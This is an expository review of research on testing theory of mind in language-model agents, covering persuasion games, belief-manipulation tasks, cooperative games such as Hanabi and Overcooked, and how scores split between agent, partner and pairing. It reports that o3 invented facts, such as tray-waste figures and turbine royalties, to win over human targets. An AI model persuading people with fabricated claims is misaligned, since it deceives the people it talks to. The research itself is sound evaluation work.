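In MindGames, a persuader has eight messages to talk a target into one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals are AI policies, and each can raise, lower or have no effect on three attributes: the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Depending on its values, the target may like, dislike or be indifferent to each attribute.

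Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target likes all three attributes equally. The target adds up the effects it knows and counts unknown ones as zero.

| Proposal | True effects | Unknown to the target | Total at the start | Total after full disclosure | Total after hearing only A's and C's missing effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1 | third | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | second and third | 1 | 3 | 1 |
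| C | 1, 1, −1 | third | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The target chooses C if the persuader discloses nothing, and B if the persuader discloses everything. To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to disclose the missing facts about A and C and say nothing about B. Both facts are needed, since disclosing only the one about A leaves A and C tied at 2. The right disclosure also depends on the target's values. If the target disliked the third attribute, learning that A raises it and C lowers it would make A less attractive and C more attractive.

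In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, it has to ask or infer.

A persuader could also stumble on the right facts. Two of the nine facts are needed, two must stay hidden, and the target already knows the other five. If the persuader picks a fact at random $n$ times, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

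The first factor is the probability that the persuader picks neither harmful fact, and the bracket is the probability that it picks both needed facts, given that it picks neither harmful one. The product peaks at 7.5% for six picks and then falls towards zero, because a persuader that keeps picking facts eventually reveals a harmful one.

### What o1-preview didn't ask

The game comes from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which people and language models tried to persuade a bot. The bot always chooses the proposal with the highest total. It answers questions about its knowledge and values truthfully, takes every disclosure at face value and never volunteers anything. GPT-4o sorts the incoming messages into disclosures and questions, and the replies follow a script.

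The 124 human persuaders succeeded in 29% of 202 hidden games and 22% of 199 revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, succeeded in 78% of revealed games. In hidden games, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not significantly better than a 10% baseline, which Moore and colleagues set slightly above the best random score.

The messages may explain this. O1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. People's success rate in the hidden condition rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well after one message as after eight, so the replies weren't helping them.

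The researchers then changed the prompt, running 20 hidden games for each version. Seeing an example of a well-played game raised o1-preview's success rate from about 20% to 60%. When it had to pick its moves from a menu that listed asking and disclosing as separate options, the rate reached 80%, about as high as in the revealed condition. Telling it that it could ask questions made it ask more often but didn't clearly help. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models also asked more under these prompts, in some cases in every game, but did no better, so asking helps only a model that can use the answers.

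So o1-preview could probably represent the bot's knowledge and values. It used this information well once it had it, and collected it when a menu listed that option. Its main failing was that it didn't seek the information unprompted. Whether this counts as a missing part of theory of mind is debatable. Moore and colleagues think it does, because knowing what to ask requires some idea of what drives the other person's choice. But an agent could also fail to ask because it is bad at gathering information of any kind.

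### From a bot to people

In the 2026 study, Moore and colleagues used the same game but varied the target across three experiments. The first used the same bot as the target, with OpenAI's o3 (the April 2025 version) as the persuader, and compared its results with those of the 124 people. In the second, people played the target. The researchers assigned them values, such as liking development speed, and paid them a dollar for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The second experiment had 152 participants and the third had 79, counting both persuaders and targets.

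| Target | Persuader | Success when hidden (games) | Success when revealed (games) | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) | 0.071 |
| Bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) | below 0.001 |
| People in assigned roles | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) | 0.88 |
| People in assigned roles | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) | 0.26 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) | 0.077 |
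| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) | 0.005 |

When the target was a bot, people clearly beat o3 in the hidden condition and o3 clearly beat people in the revealed one (p < 0.001 for both). When the targets were human, o3 had the higher success rate in both conditions, but its lead was significant only in the revealed condition (p = 0.005 with assigned roles and 0.013 with real values). In the hidden condition, its lead could be due to chance (p = 0.10 and 0.58). So the evidence that o3 persuades better than people comes mainly from games in which it was told what the target knew and wanted. For human targets in the hidden condition, it is safer to conclude only that o3 did no worse than people. That is still a large change from the hidden condition with the bot, where o3 succeeded 6% of the time and people 29%.

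The samples are also less solid than the participant numbers suggest. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, didn't fit the target's values and information. They dropped 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. The 94% figure comes from 17 of 18 games. When they put the excluded games back, o3's lead over people in the hidden condition of the third experiment became significant (p = 0.007, or 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests), while its gain from seeing the target's state was no longer significant (p = 0.13).

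Another problem is that Moore and colleagues compared success with human targets to 7.5%, the best that random disclosure can achieve against the bot. A person who ignored the conversation and picked one of the three proposals at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time. The human persuaders' 34% and 37% are barely above that. O3's 51% is higher, but its 43% came from only 23 games and isn't clearly above chance. A group of targets who chose a second time without hearing from a persuader would have given a better baseline.

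### Why o3 did better with people

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades without planning theory of mind, and they consider several ways in which it might do so.

People may have told o3 what it needed to know without being asked. o3 asked 4.7 questions per hidden game with the bot but only 0.4 with people in assigned roles, yet those people disclosed about as much as the bot did. For example, a target who asks which option is best for the environment has already revealed a value. If o3 relied mainly on such clues, which the bot never gives, it may well have modelled its partners.

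To check, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen given the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden condition with assigned roles, those facts would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, both when o3 was the persuader and when a person was. They argue that cooperation therefore can't be the whole explanation, because if persuaders had used what their human partners volunteered to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too.

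This argument is weaker than it looks, because a persuader stops trying to persuade once the target agrees. In the example above, if the persuader discloses only A's missing fact, A and C are tied at 2. The bot resolves ties by keeping whichever proposal it preferred earlier, so it stays with C. A person might reasonably switch to A, since the persuader wants it and switching seems to have no downside. The persuader then has no reason to mention C's drawback, and the replay counts the game as one that the bot would have resisted. The human persuaders' results support this, since they persuaded the real bot in 29% of hidden games, when they had to keep going until it agreed.

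Rhetoric is another explanation, and the published conversations contain plenty of it. In one about school lunches, the target preferred a proposal that was good for animal welfare and offered more choice. O3 replied that too much choice leads pupils to eat less healthily and throw away up to a fifth of their trays, and the target gave way. The game specifies only whether each proposal raises or lowers an attribute, so o3 had invented the claim about trays. In the third experiment, it also invented reef-like turbine bases and a 2% royalty for coastal towns.

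Rhetoric doesn't seem to have led the role-playing targets to make bad choices. They chose the same proposal as the bot would have in 61% of games, a different one that looked equally good on the information they had in 20%, and one that was actually better for them in 19%. They almost never chose a worse one. The person and the bot chose differently in every success that the replay can't explain, so nearly all of these successes left the target at least as well off as the bot's choice would have. This is also true in the example, where A is actually worth 2 to the target and C only 1. Rhetoric may have influenced choices between options that looked equal, but so might politeness. Rhetoric had more scope in the third experiment, because targets could change their minds about what they valued.

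Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 won by giving its partner a large amount of information. It disclosed roughly twice as many facts as people did. Larger studies of persuasion make this plausible. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counted the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations and estimates that their density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise attributes much of AI's advantage over expert persuaders to the number of claims the AI makes. These findings are correlational, and the first study's average correlation between density and persuasion has a wide interval, from 0.05 to 0.99.

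The results in MindGames don't support the explanation that agents succeed by disclosing more information. When Moore and colleagues controlled for the amount of information, the number of distinct facts disclosed didn't predict success in either experiment with people. With role-playing targets, longer messages were associated with less success (p = 0.012). However, the samples are small, and the count of facts excludes invented details, which may have been more persuasive than the nine official facts.

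The wider literature contains mixed evidence on whether knowing the audience helps at all. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 became significantly more persuasive when it had people's sociodemographic details. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and cites a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation didn't work. But someone's age and education are a poor guide to which facts they are missing, so these studies don't test the kind of partner model that MindGames rewards.

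None of this establishes that o3 ignored its human partners, because nobody measured what it believed about them. Researchers could test this by having o3 write all eight messages before the conversation begins, then sending them regardless of what the partner replies. If o3 persuaded just as many people, it wouldn't need to learn anything from its partner. If it persuaded fewer, the replies must have mattered, though perhaps only because people dislike being ignored.

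### Is the bot a purer test or an unnatural one?

The claim that o3 shows no planning theory of mind rests almost entirely on the hidden games with the bot. The argument for using the bot is that it removes most ways to succeed without modelling it. It can't be charmed or worn down, and its values change from game to game, so no single pitch works every time. Moore and colleagues compare persuading the bot to other artificial tasks in psychology, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Nobody does this in daily life, but it reveals a process that easier tasks hide.

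O3's conversations with the bot do show a weakness. It tended to make its case before asking what the bot liked, and by then it had often said too much. In one hidden game, it opened by saying that proposal A would speed up AI development and increase public trust. It repeated this in its next two messages, and only then asked whether the bot liked those effects. The bot disliked both. O3 later claimed that A's effect on safety was more than three times the size of the others, although effects in the game have no magnitudes. Across all hidden games, o3 asked nearly as many questions as people did (4.7 against 6.1), but it disclosed more than twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

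The bot is also an unusual conversation partner because it never volunteers relevant information. People normally do, and language models learn from text in which they do. A model that waits for such information will do badly, even if it would have used it well. Moore and colleagues accept this, and list poor multi-step planning and memory limits as further explanations for poor performance. Simulated users often volunteer too much, which would inflate the same model's score.

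Other features of the bot affect the score for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Its rule for ties always works against the persuader. It can also miss what a persuader tells it, because GPT-4o sorts the messages and makes mistakes. A human rater who checked 74 messages from the three experiments found 34 that disclosed something, and GPT-4o had missed eight of them. When a message contains neither a disclosure nor a question, the bot replies that it is perfectly rational and will answer questions about what it knows or likes. A person who types "hello" therefore gets a useful hint, which a persuader that fills every message with arguments may see too late to use.

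The human results with the bot are puzzling too. People did slightly worse when they could read what the target knew and wanted off the screen. If the hidden condition is hard because people have to find this out, they should have done much better. Some people won every game and others won none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions and with keeping track of up to seventeen pieces of information. The 29% shows that some people can find out what the bot wants and use it, but it isn't a good estimate of how many can.

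The bot is a better test than a person of whether an agent will look for hidden information and choose its words accordingly, but it is a poor guide to how persuasive the agent will be. Comparing results from the bot and a person can't show which difference between them mattered, because a person volunteers information, no longer resolves ties against the persuader, and is open to rhetoric. A series of bots could test these differences separately. One could keep the same decision rule but mention something it values in each reply. Another could volunteer no information but resolve ties in the persuader's favour. If o3's success in the hidden condition rose sharply with the first of these bots, cooperative disclosure would be the likely explanation.

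### Changing beliefs by moving things around

A test from June 2026 seems to contradict the result with the bot. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about someone else's beliefs.

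GPT-5, released in August 2025, only a few months after o3, solved about 80% of the 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, who had 15 tasks each. This looks like planning theory of mind.

The characters' rules explain much of the difference. They believe only what they observe and never make assumptions. Anyone in a room sees everything that happens there, and anyone outside it sees nothing. Containers are opaque, so a character knows what is inside only after watching it go in. Characters also go wherever they are sent. Writing $b_i(x)$ for what character $i$ believes about object $x$, the rule after each event is roughly

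$$b_i(x) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{the true state of } x & \text{if } i \text{ can see it} \\ b_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A belief here is a record of the last thing the character saw. The agent has to keep this record accurately, which counts as a partner model by the definition used here, though a thin one. It never has to find out what Olivia wants or already believes, because she has no wants and everyone starts in the same room. A human partner might question the agent's instructions to move between rooms, or refuse to follow them.

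The task therefore resembles the revealed condition of MindGames, in which o3 also did far better than people. Both models could plan with a partner's mental state when they were given it or could calculate it. In the hidden condition, a model must also discover that state, which Slater and colleagues didn't test.

In 440 of the tasks, at least one character had to end up with a false belief. GPT-5 solved 80% of these and people solved 55%. In the other 160, every belief the characters had to end up with was true, and there was no significant difference between GPT-5 and people (about 88% and 89%). Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, also solved 88% of the true-belief tasks, but only one of the 440 others. An agent can bring about many true beliefs just by putting things where they belong while everyone is watching. If its partners see everything and forget nothing, it doesn't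 have to consider what anyone knows. A benchmark made up only of true-belief tasks would have ranked Claude 3 Haiku level with GPT-5.

The comparison with people also has limits. People used a drag-and-drop display, while the models worked in text. Slater and colleagues introduced the display after people did unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. They also admitted only people who had passed two simple false-belief tasks. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding, which suggests that something besides the structure of the task influenced its performance.

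Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions, by telling a story in which the goal came about and asking what everyone believed. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly far more often than it acted correctly (355 against 209 out of 440). GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but it passed 74 tasks only by acting and 62 only by answering. So even with partners this simple, a model can pass a task in one form and fail it in the other.

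### Giving the agent its partner's thoughts

Giving agents their partner's hidden state, as TERMS-Bench did in price negotiations, can also show whether knowing about the partner helps in a task at all. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, October 2026) includes such a comparison. Its method trains a model to predict its partner's reasoning as a short series of internal vectors, rather than in words, before choosing its own action. The paper tests this method in several games, including Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups, so each does better if it avoids fetching the same onion as the other or blocking its way.

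One agent in the comparison has an "oracle partner", meaning that before each move it receives its partner's actual intention and next action, which the researchers take from the partner's next turn. All the agents and their partners used the model Qwen3-8B. Over three kitchen layouts, the untrained agent averaged 94.7. The average was 96.4 for the agent told to think about its partner, 106.7 for the agent given the new training, and 117.7 for the agent with the oracle.

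Giving an agent its partner's thoughts raises its score in Overcooked by 23 points, so the game rewards an agent that can anticipate its partner. The trained model gained about half that much. If the rise had been near zero, a high score would have been no evidence of partner modelling, since even perfect knowledge of the partner wouldn't have improved it. This happens in rock-paper-scissors once an agent has noticed that its partner always plays Rock.

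A large $V$ shows that the information is useful, but not that a successful agent inferred it. The trained model's 12-point gain could have come from better cooking. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore asked the models multiple-choice questions about their partners during the game. Training raised accuracy from 42% to 52% on questions about what the partner believed the agent was doing, and from 55% to 64% on questions about the partner's next action, where guessing would give 17%. This makes it more likely that at least part of the gain came from better modelling of the partner.

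The oracle gives the agent both its partner's intention and its partner's next action, which a tester might want to separate. An agent that knows the other cook is about to step left can avoid a collision without knowing what the cook wants. Giving the agent only the intention in one run and only the next action in another would show how much each helps. Sivakumaran and colleagues report the oracle comparison only for Overcooked, so it doesn't show whether partner modelling helps as much in their negotiation, Hanabi and Decrypto tasks.

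MindGames has a similar control, a revealed condition that gives the persuader the target's knowledge and values. For o3, $V$ is 59 percentage points with the bot and 15 with people in assigned roles, and the 15 could be due to chance. The result with people fits the idea that a persuader has less reason to work out what human targets know and value, but with 43 games in one condition and 35 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

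A low $V$ may mean only that the agent could not use the information it received. Knowing the bot's values raised o3's success rate tenfold, but the human persuaders' $V$ with the bot was −7 points, so a tester who had studied only people might have concluded that this information is useless in the game. A tester who finds no benefit should therefore repeat the control with an agent known to exploit such information or, if the game is simple enough, with a program that calculates the best move. A benefit needs checking too, because extra text about the partner may simply remind the agent to think about the partner. Supplying another partner's thoughts, as BASIS did with users' beliefs, would show whether this is the case.

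## How much of the score belongs to the agent, the partner and the pairing?

Testers can still trust a ranking if an easy partner adds 20 points to every agent's score, but not if the partner suits some agents better than others. In the MindGames persuasion task, people clearly beat o3 when the target was a bot with hidden values, but not when the targets were human. Testers have to try several agents with several partners and compare the combinations to find out how much of a score comes from the pairing.

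### Reasoning one step further than the partner

One way for an agent to suit its partner is to reason about it to the right depth. Researchers number these depths as orders of theory of mind. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, works out what such a partner would do, and picks the best reply. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1, and so on:

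$$\hat b = \pi_P^{(k-1)}(s), \qquad \pi_A^{(k)}(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s, a, \hat b)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\hat b$ is the move that an order-$k$ agent expects from its partner, and $Q(s, a, \hat b)$ is the value of replying with $a$. This definition doesn't require the agent to check whether it is right about its partner's order.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired agents of orders 0, 1 and 2, all built on the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B. Their simplest game lasts 15 rounds. In every round, two players who can't communicate each choose A or B. Both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In the version with one-step memory, each player sees only what the other chose in the previous round. The game starts as if both had just chosen the same option, say A.

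An order-0 agent reacts to its partner's last choice and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay for that reason, so it switches. If one player switches and the other stays, they have different options from then on and earn the maximum of 75 points. Two players who both switch keep moving back and forth together, and two who both stay never separate, so these pairs earn nothing. The average scores over 30 runs were as follows:

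| Agent | With order-0 partner | With order-1 partner | With order-2 partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Order 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| Order 2 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Average | 25 | 50 | 25 | 33.3 |

A tester who used only an order-0 partner would conclude that the order-1 agent is perfect and the order-2 agent hopeless, while a tester who used only an order-1 partner would conclude the opposite.

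In this game, two agents coordinate only if one switches and the other stays, which is enough to explain these results. Mu and colleagues interpret them more broadly, as showing that two agents coordinate best when their orders differ by one. But order-0 and order-2 agents make exactly the same moves, so no partner could help distinguish an agent that ignores its partner's mind from one that reasons about it two levels deep. Both also score lower on average than an agent that flips a coin each round, which would earn about 37.5 points with any partner.

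The pattern also appeared in harder tasks. In one task, two agents had to cross a small grid to reach their own goals without blocking each other. Pairs whose orders differed by one averaged about 6 steps, while other pairs averaged 23 to 30, with failures counted as 30. In the cooking game Overcooked, pairs one order apart averaged 44 to 51 steps, and the rest averaged 84 to 100.

With three options instead of two, the effect almost disappeared. Pairs one order apart averaged 64 points and the others 57. Each choice now had two good replies, so agents could more easily succeed by accident. But Mu and colleagues also raised the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

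### Splitting the score

Psychologists have long had a method for data like these. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s, as Kenny (2021) recounts. One of the examples in Kenny's *Social Relations Modeling Information* (1998) is how much Sandy trusts Mark. This depends on how much Sandy trusts people in general (the actor effect), how much people in general trust Mark (the partner effect), and whatever is particular to Sandy's trust in Mark (the relationship effect). For an interactive test, the score of agent $i$ with partner $j$ in run $r$ becomes

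$$S_{ijr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ the agent effect, $\beta_j$ the partner effect, $\gamma_{ij}$ the pairing effect and $\varepsilon_{ijr}$ noise.

In the game with one-step memory, the overall mean is 33.3. The order-2 agent averages 25, so its agent effect is −8.3. The order-1 partner averages 50, so its partner effect is +16.7. The mean plus these two effects is 41.7, but the two scored 75 together, so the pairing effect is +33.3. For an order-1 agent paired with a copy of itself, the pairing effect is −66.7.

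Squaring the effects and adding them up over the nine pairings gives 1,250 for the agents, 1,250 for the partners and 10,000 for the pairings, so 10% of the variation belongs to the agent, 10% to the partner and 80% to the pairing. Mu and colleagues don't report this split; it is calculated from their published scores. There is no noise term because every run of a given pairing ended with the same score. The agent and partner shares are equal because both players always receive the same points.

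Even 10% overstates the agent's share. The order-1 agent has the best average only because two of its three partners switch. If the pool had contained one partner that switches and one that stays, every agent would have averaged 37.5, and the agent effect would have been zero.

The usual statistical correction leads to the same conclusion. An agent's average over a few partners depends partly on which partners it happened to get, and Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* explains how to subtract this effect. In Kenny's example of six people who rate each other, the correction lowers the estimated variance between actors from 1.77 to 1.31. In the nine pairings, the variance between the agents' averages is 208 and the correction is 833, so the estimate is negative, which researchers conventionally treat as zero. The split of 10%, 10% and 80% therefore describes these nine pairings and is not an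 estimate for agents in general.

In human interactions, each person and their pairing can account for different shares of the variation. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) analyses who seeks advice from whom. After accounting for friendships and the organisational chart, it attributes 23% of the remaining variation to the person seeking advice, 43% to the person who might give it and 34% to the pair.

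### What a tester needs to run

A full design includes every pairing. A tester who pairs every agent with the same partner sees only one column of the table and can't separate an agent's general skill from its fit with that partner. Self-play gives only the diagonal, which is three zeros in Mu and colleagues' game. Kenny notes that the social relations model can't be used when each person belongs to only one pair, as in most studies of married couples. A benchmark has the same problem if every agent plays only with a copy of itself.

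The agents also need to swap seats, because roles can differ in difficulty or importance. In Decrypto, miscommunications between language models depended mainly on which model played Bob. Finally, the tester has to run each pairing several times. With only one run, an unusually good score could come from a good match or from luck.

Testing ten agents in all 100 ordered pairings, including each agent with itself, would take 3,000 games at 30 runs per pairing. What Kenny calls a block design, in which every member of one group meets every member of another, needs fewer games. Ten agents with the same four partners would need 1,200, or 2,400 with swapped seats. This design allows a fair comparison of the agents, but only with those four partners.

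### An agent that works out which partner it has

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and counts how often each has failed to predict the real partner's move. One version, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the simulated partner with the fewest errors. Another, Hedge, picks one at random, favoring those with fewer errors. The agent then chooses the best reply to the predicted move.

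In the game with one-step memory, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with a partner of order 1. The 5-point difference comes from one round, because Follow-the-Leader starts with an estimate of order 0 and then corrects it. Hedge scored between 70 and 73 with all three partners.

When two copies of the Follow-the-Leader agent played each other, they scored zero. They started in the same position and followed the same rule, so they kept making the same choice, which is the only thing this game penalizes. Two Hedge agents scored 68 on average, because their random picks soon led them to different choices. Similarity was a handicap here, though it usually makes a partner easier to deal with. A tester who relied on self-play would have rejected the Follow-the-Leader agent, even though it does almost perfectly with all three fixed partners. Testing with only those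 partners would have missed its failure with a copy.

The split also depends on which agents are in the sample. Adding the adaptive agent, Follow-the-Leader, to the three original agents, with the same three partners, raises the agent's share of the variation from 10% to 30% and lowers the pairing's share from 80% to 65%. The shares change because the sample now includes an agent that does well with every partner, as an agent with functional theory of mind should.

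However, the test suited the adaptive agent unusually well, since each fixed partner followed one of the three rules the agent was considering. Mu and colleagues also compared agents in Overcooked across a wider range of partners, including a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agents, Follow-the-Leader and Hedge, needed 48.1 and 49.2 steps on average, while the agents with fixed orders needed 56 to 65. But the agent trained by reinforcement learning, which has no module for reasoning about its partner, needed 49.1, though the adaptive agents' results varied less from game to game.

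### Hanabi and the strength of the partner

In some tasks, a strong player improves almost any team. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models at Hanabi. When each model had to keep its own notes on what everyone knew, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and one to four o4-mini players scored in between.

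If there were no pairing effects and every seat mattered equally, a mixed team's score would lie on a straight line between the two models' self-play scores. One Grok player in a team of five would then add 0.7 points to the score of an all-o4-mini team. Ramesh and colleagues report a gain of about 1.7. The stronger player may have contributed more than its share, or the gap between the models may be wider in five-player games than on average. A mixed score between the two self-play scores doesn't rule out a pairing effect, because a badly matched team could fall well below the line and still outscore a team made up only of the weaker model. Ramesh and colleagues mixed only one pair of models, never included two Grok players in a mixed team, and call their evidence preliminary.

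Results from November 2026 cover much stronger models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that play Hanabi and improve them by testing them in self-play. The finished programs then played without any further help from the models. Their partners included bots trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a set of conventions that human players have published. Some of the average scores were:

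| Agent | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning agent | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The first two agents scored about the same with the bots trained on human games, but Claude's program scored almost three times as much with the Will-Hanabi bot. When Claude received a written description of that bot's conventions, its programs scored nearly as well with the bot as the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05). Much of the original shortfall therefore came from not knowing the conventions rather than from being bad at working out what a partner means.

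Chirra and colleagues tested eight kinds of agent that hadn't received the conventions: four from earlier methods and four whose programs came from recent language models. Across these two types of partner, the same split, again calculated from the published averages, attributes about 59% of the variation in scores to the partner, 33% to the agent and 8% to the pairing, which here includes noise. Most agents that did well with one type of partner did fairly well with the other, and almost all did much worse with the Will-Hanabi bot.

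But the pairing can have a large effect on one agent even when it accounts for a small share of the score overall. Agents lost an average of 8 points when their partners changed from the bots trained on human games to the Will-Hanabi bot, while the Off-Belief Learning agent lost 14.5. Anyone choosing between that agent and Claude's program would need to know which kind of partner the chosen agent would play with.

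An agent doesn't have to specialise in one of the two. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network in self-play and rewarded it for matching the moves of a program that knew the conventions. The version based on a program written by GPT-6 Astra scored 21.75 with the bots trained on human games and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than that bot scores with itself.

### Targets that leave no room for error

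The way a test counts success can create a pairing effect even when an agent behaves much the same in every team. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had language models play a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120, everyone may lose what they have left. The group reaches exactly 120 if every player contributes 2 in every round.

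Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did almost exactly this and always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen tended to contribute 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the group 2 units short. The same habit did little harm in groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20, which contributed more than they needed to. One Grok agent was enough to get five Qwen agents to the target in most games.

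A success rate therefore makes Qwen look like a terrible partner for Gemini and an acceptable one for Grok, though the main difference is how much the other players overpaid. Success rates also overstate how well Grok does. When it played with copies of itself, its groups always reached the target, but each player kept only 5 of its 40 units on average. Reporting how far a group missed or exceeded the target would show both problems.

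The models responded to their partners, but often not in a useful way. When Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted players who always contributed 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the five models. The risk of losing everything explained at most 5%, including its interaction with the type of partner. For a player who always made the most profitable choice, the risk would have explained half of the variation. A large share for partner type shows only that a model reacted to its partners, not that it scored well. Qwen, for example, contributed more when its partners gave nothing, although the group then could not reach the target.

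### Larger partners in conversation

The two sides of a conversation can score differently, and averaging their scores can credit an agent with its partner's success. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write down, before speaking, what they and their partner might be thinking. The models then acted out scenes from Sotopia, a collection of social situations in which each character has a private goal. In one, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Another language model scored each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal.

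Most of the evaluation used self-play and reported the average of the two characters. In a separate experiment on the hardest scenes, Hwang and colleagues paired their trained agents with untrained partners of four sizes, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The trained agent with 7 billion parameters had these results:

| Partner's size (billions of parameters) | Average goal score of both | Agent's own goal score | Partner's goal score (calculated) |
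|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 | 4.39 | 6.07 |
| 7 | 5.41 | 4.34 | 6.48 |
| 14 | 5.75 | 4.27 | 7.23 |
| 32 | 5.86 | 4.14 | 7.58 |

The average rose with the partner's size, but only because the partner's goal score rose. The agent's goal score fell slightly. The agent's overall score, which also covers relationships and knowledge gained, did rise, but the drop in its goal score contradicts Hwang and colleagues' statement that it improved consistently with partner size across all dimensions. We can't tell from the scores whether a larger partner was better at pursuing its own goal or the agent gave way more easily.

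The partner also affected which method looked better. For agents with 3 billion parameters, training gave a higher goal score than prompting alone when the partner had 3 or 14 billion parameters, and a lower one when the partner had 7 or 32 billion. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The largest was 0.40 points in favour of prompting, with the 7-billion partner. A tester who had used only that partner would have advised against the training.

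### Ratings from an arena

In a live arena, agents play whoever is available, and a rating system is meant to adjust for the strength of their opponents. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and participating teams of a NeurIPS 2025 competition, describes an arena where 944 agents from 76 teams played four games. The paper is unrelated to the MindGames persuasion task. The games included Secret Mafia, in which two of six players secretly work against the rest.

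The arena used TrueSkill, which represents each agent's skill by an estimate and a measure of uncertainty, and updates both after every game. In a two-player game, its prediction has roughly this form:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{c}\right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the estimated skills, $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability, and $c$ reflects luck and uncertainty. The formula has a term for the agent and one for its opponent, but none for the pairing. In rock-paper-scissors, TrueSkill would give an agent that always plays Rock a high skill estimate in a pool of agents that always play Scissors, and a low one in a pool of agents that always play Paper.

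In one competition, the team RLGaming reported that its trained agents had fitted too closely to particular opponents' habits in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields. Such an agent's rating would depend on how many of its opponents had those habits.

The competition had separate divisions for small open models and for models of any size. The two divisions had different opponents and their ratings don't share a scale, so the organisers advise against comparing them directly. A team called In2AI entered the same 8-billion-parameter model in both divisions of the contest that combined the three games other than Secret Mafia. It won both, with a rating of 34.2 among the small models and 38.0 in the open division. In Secret Mafia, the best small agent had a rating of 27.2 and the winner of the open division only 13.9, which doesn't mean that small models are better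 at the game.

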